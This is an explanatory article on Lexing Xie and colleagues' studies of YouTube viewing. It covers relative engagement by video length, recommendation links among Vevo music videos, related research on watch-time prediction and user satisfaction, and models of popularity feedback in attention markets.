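# Lexing Xie's studies of attention on YouTube: watch time and recommendation links

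## The researchers, their question and the public data they used

Lexing Xie is a professor of computer science at the Australian National University (ANU), where she directs the Computational Media Lab. According to ANU's *Professor Lexing Xie* page, her recent work includes a mathematical account of the "online attention market", in which videos, songs and posts compete for people's limited time. Two of her YouTube studies measure how videos win and hold attention. She wrote both papers with Siqi Wu, the first author, and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu. Wu was a doctoral student at ANU from 2016 to 2020, and Xie and Rizoiu jointly supervised the doctorate, according to Wu's curriculum vitae.

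Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2017), in *Beyond Views*, measured how long people watch 5.3 million YouTube videos and tested whether watch time can be predicted before a video has any viewers. Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2019), in *Estimating Attention Flow in Online Video Networks*, mapped the recommendation links among 60,740 music videos and estimated how many views come through them. Earlier researchers had mostly modelled view counts or tried to make recommendations more accurate. Much less was known about what viewers do after they click, or how recommenders affect the attention of a whole audience.

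The team used public data and had no access to YouTube's internal records, although Google, which owns YouTube, gave Wu a doctoral fellowship in 2018. In 2017, the ANU Computational Media Lab reported an Australian government grant for a project on fairness in online attention.

### Clicking and staying

Both papers are based on a simple model in which people online first decide whether to click on something and then whether to stay. Wu and his co-authors use *attention* for any user activity directed at a video, such as clicking, watching, liking, sharing or commenting. *Popularity* is the number of views a video gets, and reflects the decision to click. *Engagement* is what viewers do after clicking, which the team measures by how long they watch.

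A video's view count can be a poor guide to its engagement. Wu and colleagues compared three channels, of which Blunt Force Truth, a political entertainment channel, had the fewest views per video. Its audience still tended to watch more than 80% of each video. Videos from the cooking channel KEEMI averaged 159,508 views, but people watched only about 18% of each one.

In *Measuring Collective Attention in Online Content*, a 2022 summary of the doctoral work, Wu traces the two-step picture to MusicLab, an online experiment on why hit songs do so much better than others yet are so hard to predict. Salganik, Dodds and Watts reported its results in 2006 in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. The 14,341 participants, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers, saw a list of 48 songs by bands they did not know. They could click on a song,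 listen to it, rate it and then choose whether to download it.

Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this larger group at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. In effect, they ran the history of one market eight times, which is impossible with a real market. The group without download counts served as a baseline, showing how well each song did when participants couldn't follow each other's choices.

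They ran the experiment in two layouts. One was a grid with the songs in random positions. The other was a single column, which in the eight worlds put the most downloaded songs at the top. Showing download counts made success more unequal and less predictable in both layouts, especially in the column. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 when all songs have equal shares of the downloads and approaches 1 when one song takes nearly all of them. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reports coefficients of 0.25 for the grid and 0.20 for the column when participants could not see download counts, and averages of 0.35 and 0.51 when they could. The same song could also finish in very different places in different worlds, though the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

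Salganik and colleagues did not say how the download counts produced these outcomes. Krumme and colleagues went back to the same data and proposed a mechanism. For each song they calculated the probability that a participant would click on it, which they put down to the appeal of its title, and the probability that someone who had listened would go on to download it, which they called its quality. Across the 48 songs the two were almost unrelated (R² = 0.012, on a scale where 1 would mean that appeal fully accounts for quality). So their model has two steps:

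1. A listener picks a song, with a probability that depends on its appeal, its position on the screen and its current download count.
2. The listener downloads the song with a fixed probability, its quality. Each download adds one to the count that later listeners see.

A single adjustable constant sets how much a song's appeal weighs against its growing download count. The best fit was 900 for the grid and 200 for the column, so download counts began to dominate earlier in the column. With these values, the simulated markets had Gini coefficients of 0.40 for the grid and 0.52 for the column, close to the real markets' 0.35 and 0.51. In the model, other people's choices affect which songs a listener tries but have no direct effect on whether the listener then wants to keep them.

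The two steps may not separate so cleanly on YouTube. MusicLab's participants knew nothing about the bands, while someone who clicks on an Adele video usually knows roughly what to expect. Krumme and colleagues point out that appeal and quality can go together in real markets, for instance when publishers spend more on advertising the books they expect to be good. Downloading a song also differs from watching a video to the end.

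The role of screen position carries over more easily. A recommender decides where items appear, and Wu (2021) writes in the thesis *Measuring Collective Attention in Online Content* that recommendation changes an item's ranking, which changes its appeal and, in turn, its popularity. *Beyond Views* is about whether viewers decide to keep watching, while the 2019 paper is about whether they decide to click.

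### YouTube's recommender

In 2012, YouTube shifted its priority from clicks to watch time. It explained that year in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* that it had previously designed its search and suggestions to drive views, which rewarded videos that people clicked on and then abandoned. YouTube changed its suggested videos in March and announced in October that search rankings would follow.

The new target was the total time a viewer spends on the site, over the next video and the ones after it, rather than engagement with a single video. Some creators had begun to make shorter videos so that viewers would finish a larger part of them, but YouTube told them this would not help. The company reported that people immediately watched for longer and clicked less, though it published no figures with the claim.

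The technology also changed, and Wu and colleagues summarise the designs that Google's engineers had published by 2019. The 2010 version counted how often people watched the same pairs of videos, a method that works well for videos with many views and poorly for new ones. In 2016 Paul Covington and colleagues described a system built on deep neural networks. It uses relevance and the viewer's watch and search history to assemble a large set of candidate videos, and shows the viewer the top few. Later work at Google added reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which suggestions give good results over a longer run of choices.

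In 2018, YouTube showed viewers a panel of suggestions to the right of the video, 20 by default. When a video finished, YouTube automatically played the one at the top of the panel, marked "Up next". The suggestions depended on the viewer's history and location and on the time of day, so two people watching the same video could see quite different lists. YouTube's data interface, which lets outside programs request information, also returned a list of related videos, but this list was the same for everyone.

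Autoplay matters a good deal for music because many people use YouTube as a music player and let it run. It also complicates the two-step picture, because a song that starts automatically after another one gains a view although nobody chose to click on it. Popularity then partly reflects what YouTube chose to play, which is one reason Wu, Rizoiu and Xie used music videos for their study of recommendation.

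### From tweets to viewing records

To study videos in bulk, the team first had to find them, and it did so through Twitter. From June 2014 its program collected tweets that mentioned YouTube or contained a YouTube link, and extracted the video's identifier from each link. Wu and colleagues describe what this produced for July and August 2016:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Tweets collected | 244 million |
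| Tweets with a link to a video | over 206 million |
| Different videos | 36 million |
| Videos still online with public statistics | 19.5 million |
| Videos in the final dataset | 5,331,204 |

The last step removed videos published before July 2016, because a video that people still tweet about long after its release may be unusually engaging. It also removed videos with fewer than 100 views in their first 30 days, because so few views give little evidence of how well a video holds an audience in general.

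For each remaining video, the team requested basic details, such as title, length and category, from YouTube's data interface. They then used their own program to collect daily views, total watch time and shares from YouTube's public statistics. One record in the data that Wu, Rizoiu and Xie released is for a television interview, 5 minutes and 27 seconds long, about India's goods and services tax. On its first day, the video had 70 views, about 172 minutes of watch time and two shares. That is an average of about two and a half minutes per view, or 45% of the video.

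The data are daily totals, so they don't show how individual viewers behaved. If viewers watched 45% of a video on average, nearly everyone may have left around the middle, or half may have left at once while most of the rest stayed to the end. The totals also don't separate views that began with a recommendation from those that began with a search, so the 2019 paper uses a statistical model to estimate the effect of recommendations.

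The Twitter data was incomplete because Twitter limited each free connection to 50 matching tweets a second and dropped the rest. To measure the loss, Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2020), in *Variation across Scales*, split the search among 12 connections for two weeks in November 2019 and compared the result with what a single connection received. The single connection caught 91.53% of the tweets about YouTube. Its share fell to 76% at the busiest hour, which was evening in Japan and Korea, so it caught a smaller share of tweets in Japanese and Korean (89.0%) than in other languages (92.9%). Wu estimates in the thesis that the team captured about 80% of tweets with YouTube links from 2015 to 2019, more than five billion in all.

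When a tweet is missing from the data, the video it links to may still be included through another tweet. Videos with only one or two tweets are the most likely to be missed. Coverage of professional music was close to complete. When the team followed recommendation links from the music videos it had found through Twitter, it found only five more. The choice of Twitter is probably a larger source of bias, because videos that nobody tweeted about are absent from the data no matter how many tweets the team collected.

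### What is still open in 2026

Much of this could not be repeated today. In 2023, Twitter (now X) ended the free access that the team's program relied on. YouTube stopped supporting requests for related videos, which the 2019 map of recommendation links depended on, on 7 August 2023, according to the change log for its data interface. It had already made dislike counts private in December 2021.

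View counts are still public, and since June 2026 YouTube has offered a request for retrieving video statistics in batches. A researcher could build a daily series of views by recording the counts every day, but the series couldn't cover days before the recording began. The team's program, by contrast, could retrieve a video's daily views back to its upload.

YouTube is also changing what counts as a view. In March 2025 it began to count a view of a Short, its short-video format, as soon as the video starts to play. On 27 August 2026 it announced, without giving a starting date, that it would extend this to all videos, including those that start through autoplay or because someone rests the pointer on them. It will keep a stricter count of "engaged views" for payments to creators and for most of the statistics it shows them. An engaged view requires a click or playback beyond the first frame.

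This complicates the two-step picture, because the public view count will no longer measure how often people decide to click. View counts from before and after the change will also not be comparable, and dividing watch time by public views would make audiences look less engaged even if their behaviour stayed the same.

Other researchers can still download the team's datasets and check the 2016 results. Those who want new data may be able to get it under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022. It requires very large platforms, including YouTube, to let qualifying researchers collect publicly visible data, and to give researchers vetted by a national regulator access to internal data. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the Union, such as threats to elections, public health or children. A study of how recommendations spread political videos might well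 qualify, but a general study of watch time seems less likely to.

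## Measuring how long people watch

The 5.3 million tweeted videos in the main dataset of *Beyond Views* came from 1,257,412 channels. About 1.08 million were gaming videos, 460,000 were news and 449,000 were music. Wu and colleagues used this dataset to find out how long people normally watch a video of any given length.

They also collected three smaller sets of videos that they considered high quality. The first has 67,649 clips from the verified channels of Vevo, which distributes licensed music videos for three major record companies. The second has 63 videos of songs from the 2016 Hot 100, the yearly chart of the music magazine Billboard. The third has 28,685 videos from 91 of the most viewed news channels.

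### Rankings by views and by watch time

The team ranked videos by total views and by total watch time over the first 30 days. They then took every video in the top *n* of either list and used Spearman's correlation to measure how well the two rankings agreed. This correlation is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Across all categories, it was 0.48 for the top 50 and 0.08 for the top 500. For the top 100, it was 0.80 for music and −0.34 for news.

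Total watch time equals views multiplied by the average time per view, so a three-hour talk show can have more watch time than a two-minute clip with only a small fraction of the clip's views. Songs differ less in length, which probably explains much of the agreement between the two measures in music.

The method also lowers these correlations, even if views and watch time agree well across all videos. The comparison includes only videos that rank high on either list, so a video with modest views qualifies only if its watch time is exceptional, and vice versa. This selection can't easily explain the gap between music and news, because the team used the same method for both.

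### From watch time to relative engagement

Wu and colleagues define three measures. Let v(i) be a video's views on day i after upload, w(i) the total time people spent watching it that day, and D its length. Up to day t:

- Average watch time = [w(1) + … + w(t)] ÷ [v(1) + … + v(t)]
- Watch percentage = average watch time ÷ D
- Relative engagement = the video's percentile rank in watch percentage among videos of similar length, from 0 to 1

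Dividing total watch time by views removes the effect of popularity but not the effect of video length. Wu writes in the 2022 summary that people generally spend more time on longer videos but are less likely to finish them. Ranking by average watch time therefore favours long videos, while ranking by watch percentage favours short ones. Length alone explains more than 58% of the variance in watch percentage.

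To correct for this, the team built a chart called an engagement map. They sorted the videos by length into 1,000 bins of equal width on a logarithmic scale, so the ratio of the longest to the shortest length is the same in every bin. For videos about five minutes long, a bin spans only three or four seconds. They merged bins of fewer than 50 videos with neighbouring bins, then ranked the videos in each bin by watch percentage. They also tried fitting smooth curves to the percentiles, but the curves were inaccurate for videos with the highest and lowest watch percentages.

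Three videos from the paper show what the map does:

| Video | Length | Watch percentage | Approximate time per view | Relative engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children doing karate | about 5 minutes | 70% | 3.5 minutes | 0.96 |
| Colours for toddlers | about 5 minutes | 21% | 1 minute | 0.07 |
| Live fighting show | 3 hours 49 minutes | 19% | 44 minutes | 0.99 |

The toddler video and the fighting show have almost the same watch percentage but are at opposite ends of the scale. This is because few videos of nearly four hours keep people watching for 44 minutes, while most five-minute videos keep them watching for more than one minute.

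The correction also makes a single channel's videos easier to compare. PBABowling, a professional bowling channel, posts two-minute highlights and hour-long broadcasts. Its short videos had an average watch percentage of 82% and its long ones 21%, but average relative engagement was 0.92 for the short videos and 0.78 for the long ones.

Wu and colleagues released the map with a function that takes a video's length and watch percentage and returns its relative engagement. The function compares every video with videos from summer 2016. The map also does not correct for who chooses to click. People who open a four-hour fight broadcast probably planned to stay for a while, which may not be true of people who open a short clip.

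### How stable the score is

A video's daily views can jump when people share it widely, but its relative engagement usually changes much less. Wu and colleagues found that relative engagement changed by less than 0.1 between day 7 and day 30 for 92.7% of videos. It rose by more for 4.6% and fell by more for 2.7%. In a 2017 draft of the paper, they found that it changed by less than 0.1 between day 30 and day 120 for over 94% of videos.

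Some of this stability is automatic, because the score on day 30 still includes the views from the first week. Suppose a video gets 800 views in that week with an average watch percentage of 50%, then 200 more with an average of 40%. The average over all 1,000 views falls only to 48%. The larger the share of a video's views that come in the first few days, the less later viewers can change its score.

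The team also calculated relative engagement over a moving seven-day window, which drops older views, and fitted simple curves to the result. A power law fit best, with an average error of 0.033. This is better evidence because the first week no longer affects every later value. But the low error shows only that the score followed a smooth curve, which could still rise or fall.

Whatever the reason, a video's first week gives its creator a good idea of where it will stand after a month. But the 92.7% figure is weak evidence that later viewers behave like early ones.

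### Prediction before upload

Wu and colleagues then tried to predict engagement without any viewing data from the video itself. They trained a linear regression on the 4,455,339 videos published up to 20 August and tested it on the 875,865 published in the last 11 days of the month. Besides length, the model used:

- basic details: category, language and whether the video was in high definition;
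- the topics that YouTube had assigned to the video, out of about 405,000;
- the channel's record: how often it uploaded and how its earlier videos had scored.

They report the results as R², the share of the variance that the predictions explain. With all the information, R² for relative engagement was 0.45. The channel's record alone gave 0.42, topics 0.19 and basic details 0.04. So the prediction depends mostly on who uploaded the video, and knowing its subject as well adds little.

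For watch percentage, R² reached 0.77, much higher than for relative engagement, but most of that comes from video length. Length alone explains roughly 58% of the variance, and the full model explains another 19 percentage points. That is about 45% of the variance length leaves unexplained, much the same share as the model explains for relative engagement.

The map also helped predict watch percentage. R² was 0.69 when the team predicted watch percentage directly, and 0.77 when they predicted relative engagement first and used the map to convert it to watch percentage. A linear model can't fit the curved relation between length and watch percentage, and for PBABowling it overestimated watch percentage for the long broadcasts and underestimated it for the highlights.

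"Before upload" slightly overstates how early all this information is available. YouTube's topic labels are based partly on how users engage with a video, so some of them may not exist until people have watched it. The channel's record also seems to include 30-day scores for videos uploaded as late as 20 August, which would not have been available on the 21st. Neither problem is likely to change the result much, because topics add so little and scores settle early.

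The predictions are also fairly rough for individual videos. The average error in relative engagement was 0.136 for videos about Barack Obama and 0.175, or more than 17 percentile points, for music videos. Most of the worst errors came from channels with only one or two videos in the training data, so forecasts would be among the least reliable for new creators, who might have the most use for them.

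*Engagement Prediction of Short Videos with Large Multimodal Models* (2025) analyzes the videos themselves, using models that can process images as well as text, and treats *Beyond Views* as a forerunner. It describes SnapUGC, a dataset of 90,000 short Snapchat videos with engagement figures averaged over more than 2,000 viewers per video. Videos in the 2016 data needed only 100 views, so chance affects the scores of little-watched ones far more.

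In the 2017 draft, Wu and colleagues also forecast how much total attention a video will get each day once it is online. They used a Hawkes intensity process, a model in which outside promotion brings in viewers who then bring in others. Its average error was slightly lower for daily watch time (4.93 percentile points) than for daily views (5.43). The small difference makes sense if the time each viewer spends is fairly steady, because most of the uncertainty in both forecasts then comes from the number of viewers.

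### Engagement as a sign of quality

In MusicLab, researchers could treat the share of listeners who downloaded a song as its quality. Wu and colleagues suggest that relative engagement could be a similar measure for YouTube, and they tested the idea on their three smaller sets. Of the 63 Billboard videos, 44 had a relative engagement above 0.9. The other 19 averaged 0.83, and the lowest scored 0.54. Vevo clips and videos from the top news channels also tended to score higher than ordinary music and news videos.

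The weakness of this test is how the team chose the comparison sets. Billboard's chart is based on sales, radio play and other signs of popularity. The team chose the news channels because they had the most views, and the Vevo clips because they came from professional musicians. No one had rated the individual videos for quality. The results show that successful and professionally made videos tend to hold their audiences. This is odd evidence for a measure of quality, because the paper opens by arguing that popularity is a poor measure of quality.

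Watch time is also harder to interpret for music. People who click on a hit have often heard it before and know they like it, and a song playing in the background adds watch time even when no one is looking at the screen.

Videos can have very high engagement without being high quality, as one of the paper's examples shows. A channel called Smyth Radio released a series of videos about the 2016 US presidential election, all about three hours long and similar in style. People watched six of them for between 3 and 10 minutes on average, which gave a relative engagement of 0.08. Two later videos discussed conspiracy theories and listed them in their titles. People watched these for an hour and a half on average, which gave a relative engagement of 1.0, the highest possible value.

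Wu and colleagues offer the conspiracy theories only as a possible reason their model failed to predict the two scores. The example is more important for showing what relative engagement measures. The scores correctly reflected that these videos held their viewers unusually well, but a video can do that without being accurate or good. A recommender that promoted videos on this score alone would pick these two among the first.

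An earlier study, *A Data-Driven Study of View Duration on YouTube* (Park, Naaman and Berger, 2016), found that people watched for longer when a video had more likes per view, which fits the idea that engagement reflects quality. But they also watched for longer when the comments were more negative. Engagement also differs by subject. In the 2016 data, videos about Obama tended to have high relative engagement and videos about Bollywood low, a difference that seems unlikely to reflect quality.

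### Correcting for length since 2018

Short-video companies face the same problem with length, but they can see how long each person watched. *Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network* (2025) describes D2Q, a widely cited method that sorts videos into groups by length and trains a separate model for each group to estimate how watch time is distributed within it. D2Q is similar to the engagement map, but it applies to single views instead of whole videos.

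In *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025), Liu, Han and colleagues at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, rank a person's watch time on a video against everyone else's on that video and against the same person's on other videos of similar length. Someone who stays for 20 seconds when most people leave after five ranks high on the first comparison, however long the video is. In a live test, a recommender that combined the two rankings increased total watch time by 0.32% and reduced skipping by 0.86%.

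The first comparison ranks viewers of the same video against each other, so the average score is one half for every video, including those that nearly everyone abandons. This ranking is useful for deciding whom to show a video to, but it can't be used to compare how well different videos hold attention, which relative engagement was meant to measure.

Short videos add another difficulty because people can watch them more than once. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), a paper on unwanted recommendations, found that some viewing times were longer than the video, while 21% of the recorded interactions had no watch time. An average watch percentage would not reveal either group, and it could exceed 100%, which the 2016 map doesn't allow for.

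### What viewers say they value

None of these corrections can establish whether people are glad they watched, and some companies have begun to ask them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asked users "Are you satisfied with this video?" Users' other responses to the video, such as watching and liking, tended to be stronger than their own average when they said yes and weaker when they said no.

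The researchers then trained the recommender partly on the survey answers and tested it for a week in two parts of the app. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one part and 0.5% in the other, and watch time rose by 0.6% and 0.5%. At least for small changes to this app, giving people more of what they said they liked did not mean they watched less.

This is some of the best evidence that watching and satisfaction go together, but it comes from a narrow group of viewers. The survey appeared on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those who saw it responded, which is less than one response per 10,000 views. It also appeared only after someone had watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so it missed people who left at once, who might have been the least satisfied.

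Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) is less encouraging. Meta asked Facebook users how well a video matched their interests and adjusted the results to account for people who didn't answer. Of the videos that Meta's earlier rules had identified as matching a person's interests, 48.3% were real matches. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* links those rules with likes, shares and watch time. The figure doesn't isolate watch time, and it is hard to judge without knowing how often a random video would have matched.

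In *Mend the Measurement Gap*, a study of YouTube Shorts, Google researchers Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) point out that a long view may reflect enjoyment or just passive watching, while a short one may mean that the viewer quickly got what they wanted. Their model first estimates how a person would respond to a video, given only its length, the person's habits and the circumstances of the session. It then explains the difference between the actual and estimated responses with three scores, for how much the person watches, how actively they respond and whether the response is positive or negative.

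The watching score was about the same for videos that people went on to like or dislike. This is partly by design, because the model learns the score from viewing behaviour, not from likes or dislikes. Still, the score should have differed if people watched the videos they liked for much longer than the ones they disliked. The comparison covers only people who pressed one of the buttons. Chang and colleagues do not claim that watch time is useless, and their ranking formula combines the watching score with the positive-or-negative score. In a 14-day test, the formula raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%, though the paper doesn't explain how YouTube measures enjoyment.

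## Mapping which videos YouTube links to

Wu and colleagues studied recommendations among music videos from Vevo, which at the time distributed 64 of the 100 most viewed videos on YouTube. They collected every video that verified Vevo artists active in six English-speaking countries had uploaded from December 2009 to August 2018. The 60,740 videos, by 4,435 artists, together drew about 310 million views a day. For 63 days from 1 September 2018, the team recorded each video's daily views and the videos that YouTube listed as related to it. The dataset excludes artists outside Vevo, such as Ed Sheeran.

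### Two lists of related videos

Wu and colleagues call the panel of suggestions beside a video the *recommended list*. They call the list from YouTube's data interface, which often contained more than 100 videos, the *relevant list*.

The team collected both lists every day, using a browser with no account or cookies for the recommended list. They built their recommendation network from the relevant list because it did not depend on who requested it and changed less often. But viewers never saw the relevant list, so a link in the network is only a good guess at what YouTube showed them.

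The team compared the two lists to see how well the relevant list predicted the recommendations. The top video on the relevant list had a 0.84 chance of appearing among the first 15 recommendations and a 0.34 chance of being the first, which autoplay would play next. The chance of appearing fell to 0.35 for the fifteenth video on the relevant list and below 0.05 for videos in places 41 to 50, so Wu and colleagues kept only the first 15 videos on that list. All these figures are for a viewer with no history, and the match is probably worse for someone whose past viewing affects the recommendations.

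The team also dropped links to videos outside the dataset, which left about 364,000 links a day, or six per video. The 60,740 lists of 15 had room for about 911,000 links, so roughly three in five places must have gone to videos the team did not track. A video with no in-links in this network may still have had many from the rest of YouTube.

### Unequal views and the bow-tie

The median Vevo video got 81 views a day, while the top 10% of videos got 93.1% of all views. The mean was about 5,100 views a day, and nine in ten videos got fewer. The Gini coefficient was 0.946, close to its maximum of 1, which means that two videos picked at random differ, on average, by almost twice the mean number of views.

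Wu and colleagues then split the videos into four equal groups by views and counted the links between the groups. Videos in all four groups linked most often to the most-viewed group.

They described the network as a whole using the bow-tie, a scheme computer scientists had devised for the web in 2000. Suppose that videos A, B and C link in a circle, D links to A, and C links to E. Someone who starts at A, B or C can reach the other two and return, so these three form the core. D is in the part called IN, because links lead from it to the core but not back. E is in the part called OUT, because links lead to it from the core but not back. The remaining videos are either "tendrils", which connect to IN or OUT without going through the core, or cut off from the rest.

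On 1 October 2018, the Vevo network divided as follows:

| Part | Share of videos | Share of views | Views per video (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 23.1% | 82.6% | 3.6 |
| IN | 68.5% | 12.7% | 0.2 |
| OUT | 0.35% | 3.4% | 9.7 |
| Tendrils | 2.5% | 1.1% | 0.5 |
| Disconnected | 5.5% | 0.1% | under 0.1 |

Wu and colleagues argue that the core accumulates so much attention because viewers can follow links from IN to the core but not back. The table suggests that this can explain only a small part of that attention. Even if every view of an IN video had led directly to a view of a core video, this would account for only about 15% of the core's views. Most of the rest must have come from searches, links between core videos or sources outside the dataset.

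IN is also large partly because every video has a list of outgoing links but may have no incoming ones. On average, a third of the videos had no incoming links, so they could not belong to the core even if they linked to it.

The core's boundary also depends on where the team cut the list. When they kept 50 places instead of 15, the core grew to 77% of videos and 99% of views, and IN shrank to 23% and 1%. In the small example, one extra link from B to D would bring D into the core. The shorter list is more realistic, because viewers would rarely have seen the videos further down. But the finding that more than two-thirds of videos have no path back from the core holds only for a cutoff of 15.

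The core's size also varied from day to day, between 11.5% and 30.1% of the videos over the nine weeks, although the full set of videos never changed. Its share of views varied much less, between 80.5% and 90.4%, so most of the videos that entered and left the core must have had few views.

Individual links came and went even faster. Of about 1.7 million different links the team recorded, 25.2% appeared on only one day and 3.1% every day. Among videos with 100 in-links, a quarter gained at least eight by the next day and another quarter lost at least 11.

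### When links and views diverge

If links were the main source of views, the most linked videos should also be the most viewed. Spearman's correlation between in-links and views was only 0.42. It was 0.64 for videos uploaded in 2009 and 0.27 for those uploaded in 2018. Only five videos were in the top 20 for both. "Girls Like You" was one of them, while the other three videos below were in the top 20 for only one:

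| Video | Average daily views | Average in-links |
|---|---|---|
| Maroon 5, "Girls Like You" | 7.2 million | 870 |
| The Cranberries, "Zombie" | 581,000 | 769 |
| Anna Kendrick, "Cups" | 141,000 | 419 |
| Becky G, "Sin Pijama" | 4.0 million | 28 |

Many of the most linked videos were old songs that people still played, while half of the 20 most viewed were less than a year old. Another Becky G video, "Cuando Te Bese", had 2.4 million views a day, but only one of the other 60,739 videos linked to it. Its average number of in-links over the nine weeks rounds to zero, so that link was missing on most days.

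Becky G is an American singer who often records in Spanish. Wu and colleagues suggest that links to her videos may come from Spanish-language videos or from outside Vevo, or that recommendations may not be her main source of views. It isn't possible to tell from her case which explanation is right, because the dataset leaves out most of the places where such links would be.

They also suggest that the correlation is stronger for older videos because recommendations matter more as a video ages. But a hit can get millions of views from fans and publicity in its first weeks, before many people have watched it alongside other songs. If links build up later because more people do this, the correlation would rise with age even if the links brought no views.

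### Do the rich get richer?

Videos at every quarter of the popularity ranking link most to videos in the top quarter. Wu and colleagues conclude from this that the network tends to lead viewers to popular videos and keep them there, which they say reinforces the "rich get richer" phenomenon. For that to happen, views must bring links and links must bring more views, and a map of links can't establish either effect.

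Popular videos may have many links simply because people watch them. YouTube's 2010 recommender counted how often people watched both videos in a pair, and a video with millions of views will turn up in many pairs. Outside events can also raise the views of several linked videos at once. When Adele released "Hello" in October 2015, views jumped for five of her other videos, including three that "Hello" did not link to. Viewers may have reached those three through a chain of links, or they may have heard the news and searched for her old songs. The team's record of links begins in 2018, so it doesn't include what YouTube recommended that day.

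Another weakness of the comparison between quarters is that it depends on how links should be distributed. The top quarter holds 25% of the videos, so it receives more than its share of links if they should be spread evenly over videos. But it also has more than 93% of the views, so a recommender that suggested whatever someone else was watching would nearly always pick from it.

The 20 most viewed videos had about 12% of all views but received only 1.4% of the links. If every link brought the same number of viewers, recommendations would spread attention away from these hits. But a link from a Maroon 5 video can bring far more viewers than one from an obscure song, so ARNet, the model in the second half of the paper, accounts for the linking video's views.

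Properly testing "rich get richer" would require following the same videos or channels for years. In *TubeCensus*, Eggleston, Handler and Pacheco (2026) used old copies of YouTube pages in the Internet Archive to recover past subscriber counts for a list of more than 106 million channels. They found that many channels grow slowly, then quickly, and then level off, which would not happen if success always led to more success. Growth may level off because these channels run out of people interested in their subject.

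But they also report that second channels launched by successful creators often skip the slow start, which suggests that an existing audience is an advantage. The analysis is exploratory, and the growth curves come from 75 of the largest channels of January 2014. Subscriber counts also measure a channel's total following, not how attention moves between videos.

### Attention as a market

Xie has since worked on a mathematical theory of the loop. In the talk *An Optimisation View of Online Attention Markets*, Xie (2025) compares attention with an ordinary market. When many people want a scarce product, its price rises and deters some of them. Attention markets lack this check on demand, because a video takes the same amount of time to watch however many people watch it, and its popularity attracts still more viewers.

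Zhu, Cheung and Xie (2023), in *Stability and Efficiency of Personalised Cultural Markets*, set out the basic model, which generalises the two-step model of MusicLab. In the simplest version, where all users have the same tastes, the probability that a user tries item j is:

v(j) × s(j)^r ÷ [the sum of v × s^r over all items]

Here v is the item's visibility, which depends on its appeal and its position on the screen, and s is its current market share. The exponent r sets how strongly market share affects what people try, with no effect at r = 0. After trying an item, the user takes it with probability q, its quality. If r is below 1, market shares settle in proportion to (v × q)^(1/(1−r)).

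Suppose two videos are equally visible, and viewers who try them take them 60% and 50% of the time. Their long-run shares depend on r:

| Feedback (r) | Better video | Other video |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 14% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

Feedback turns a small difference in quality into a large difference in success. But for any r below 1, if visibility stays fixed, the result doesn't depend on which video leads at the start, so a video ends up ahead only if it is better or more visible.

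That changes when the platform ranks items by popularity. Zhu and his co-authors simulated a market of 1,682 films using real ratings, with 300,000 users arriving one at a time. Results varied more from run to run, and attention was more concentrated, when films were ranked by popularity than when they were ranked by quality. The quality ranking had an unfair advantage because it used each film's true quality, which a real platform would have to estimate.

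Zhu, Cheung and Xie (2025), in *Dynamics in Two-Sided Attention Markets*, add creators, who choose the quality of their work by weighing the attention it will earn against the cost of making it. The platform can keep visibility fixed or base it on popularity, quality or both. If it makes visibility proportional to s^β, the probability of trying an item depends on s^(r+β), so ranking by popularity has the same effect as stronger feedback among users. The platform can also make β negative, which demotes popular items and weakens the feedback loop.

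Creators' decisions also strengthen the loop, because those who get more attention can afford to make better work. In the paper's simulation, cost rises with the square of quality. With this cost, the paper's condition for a single stable outcome is r + β below 0.5, whereas in the model without creators, r could be as high as 1. Above 0.5, one creator tends to take the whole market, and which one does can depend on who starts ahead.

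The simulation had 50 creators, with r at 0.3 and β at 0.1 when popularity counted, so it stayed below that limit. Under each ranking rule, all 100 random starting points led to the same result. The average quality of what users tried rose under all four rules, most when the platform used both popularity and quality, but attention also became more concentrated. Popularity ranking did better than quality ranking here, unlike in the 2023 film market, where quality was fixed and creators had no reason to improve.

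*Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) models a platform that shares a fixed sum among creators according to their rank in quality. It shows that established creators can compete so hard for the money that a newcomer with the same costs can't expect a profit. This keeps newcomers out, but it also stops the sum from being split among so many creators that none can afford to make good content. The platform could instead charge an entry fee and add it to the prize money, which in the model can raise quality.

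None of these papers estimates r for YouTube, so they don't show which side of the limit YouTube is on. They also reduce quality to a single number, or in the 2023 simulation to one number for each group of users. The results do show that a positive feedback loop doesn't have to end with one winner, and that the platform's ranking rule can determine whether it does.

*Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility* (2026), a simulation study by another group, supports the point about ranking. Early reactions to a post strongly predicted its later visibility when the recommender ranked posts by popularity, but barely predicted it (a correlation below 0.02) when the recommender suggested what similar users had liked.

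### Audits of popularity bias

*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) defines popularity bias as the tendency of recommenders to show well-known items disproportionately often. According to the paper, this bias could narrow the range of material users see, drive niche creators away, and lose the platform users in the long run. Judging what is disproportionate is difficult because an auditor must decide how often a neutral recommender would show popular videos.

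Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, started from 4,542 Shorts found by searching for the South China Sea dispute, Taiwan's 2024 election and general categories such as music and sport. From each one, a program with no account or history scrolled through 50 recommendations. It did this three times, watching each video for 3, 15 or up to 60 seconds. The total of 685,842 videos exactly equals the starting videos plus 150 recommendations for each, so it probably counts many popular Shorts more than once.

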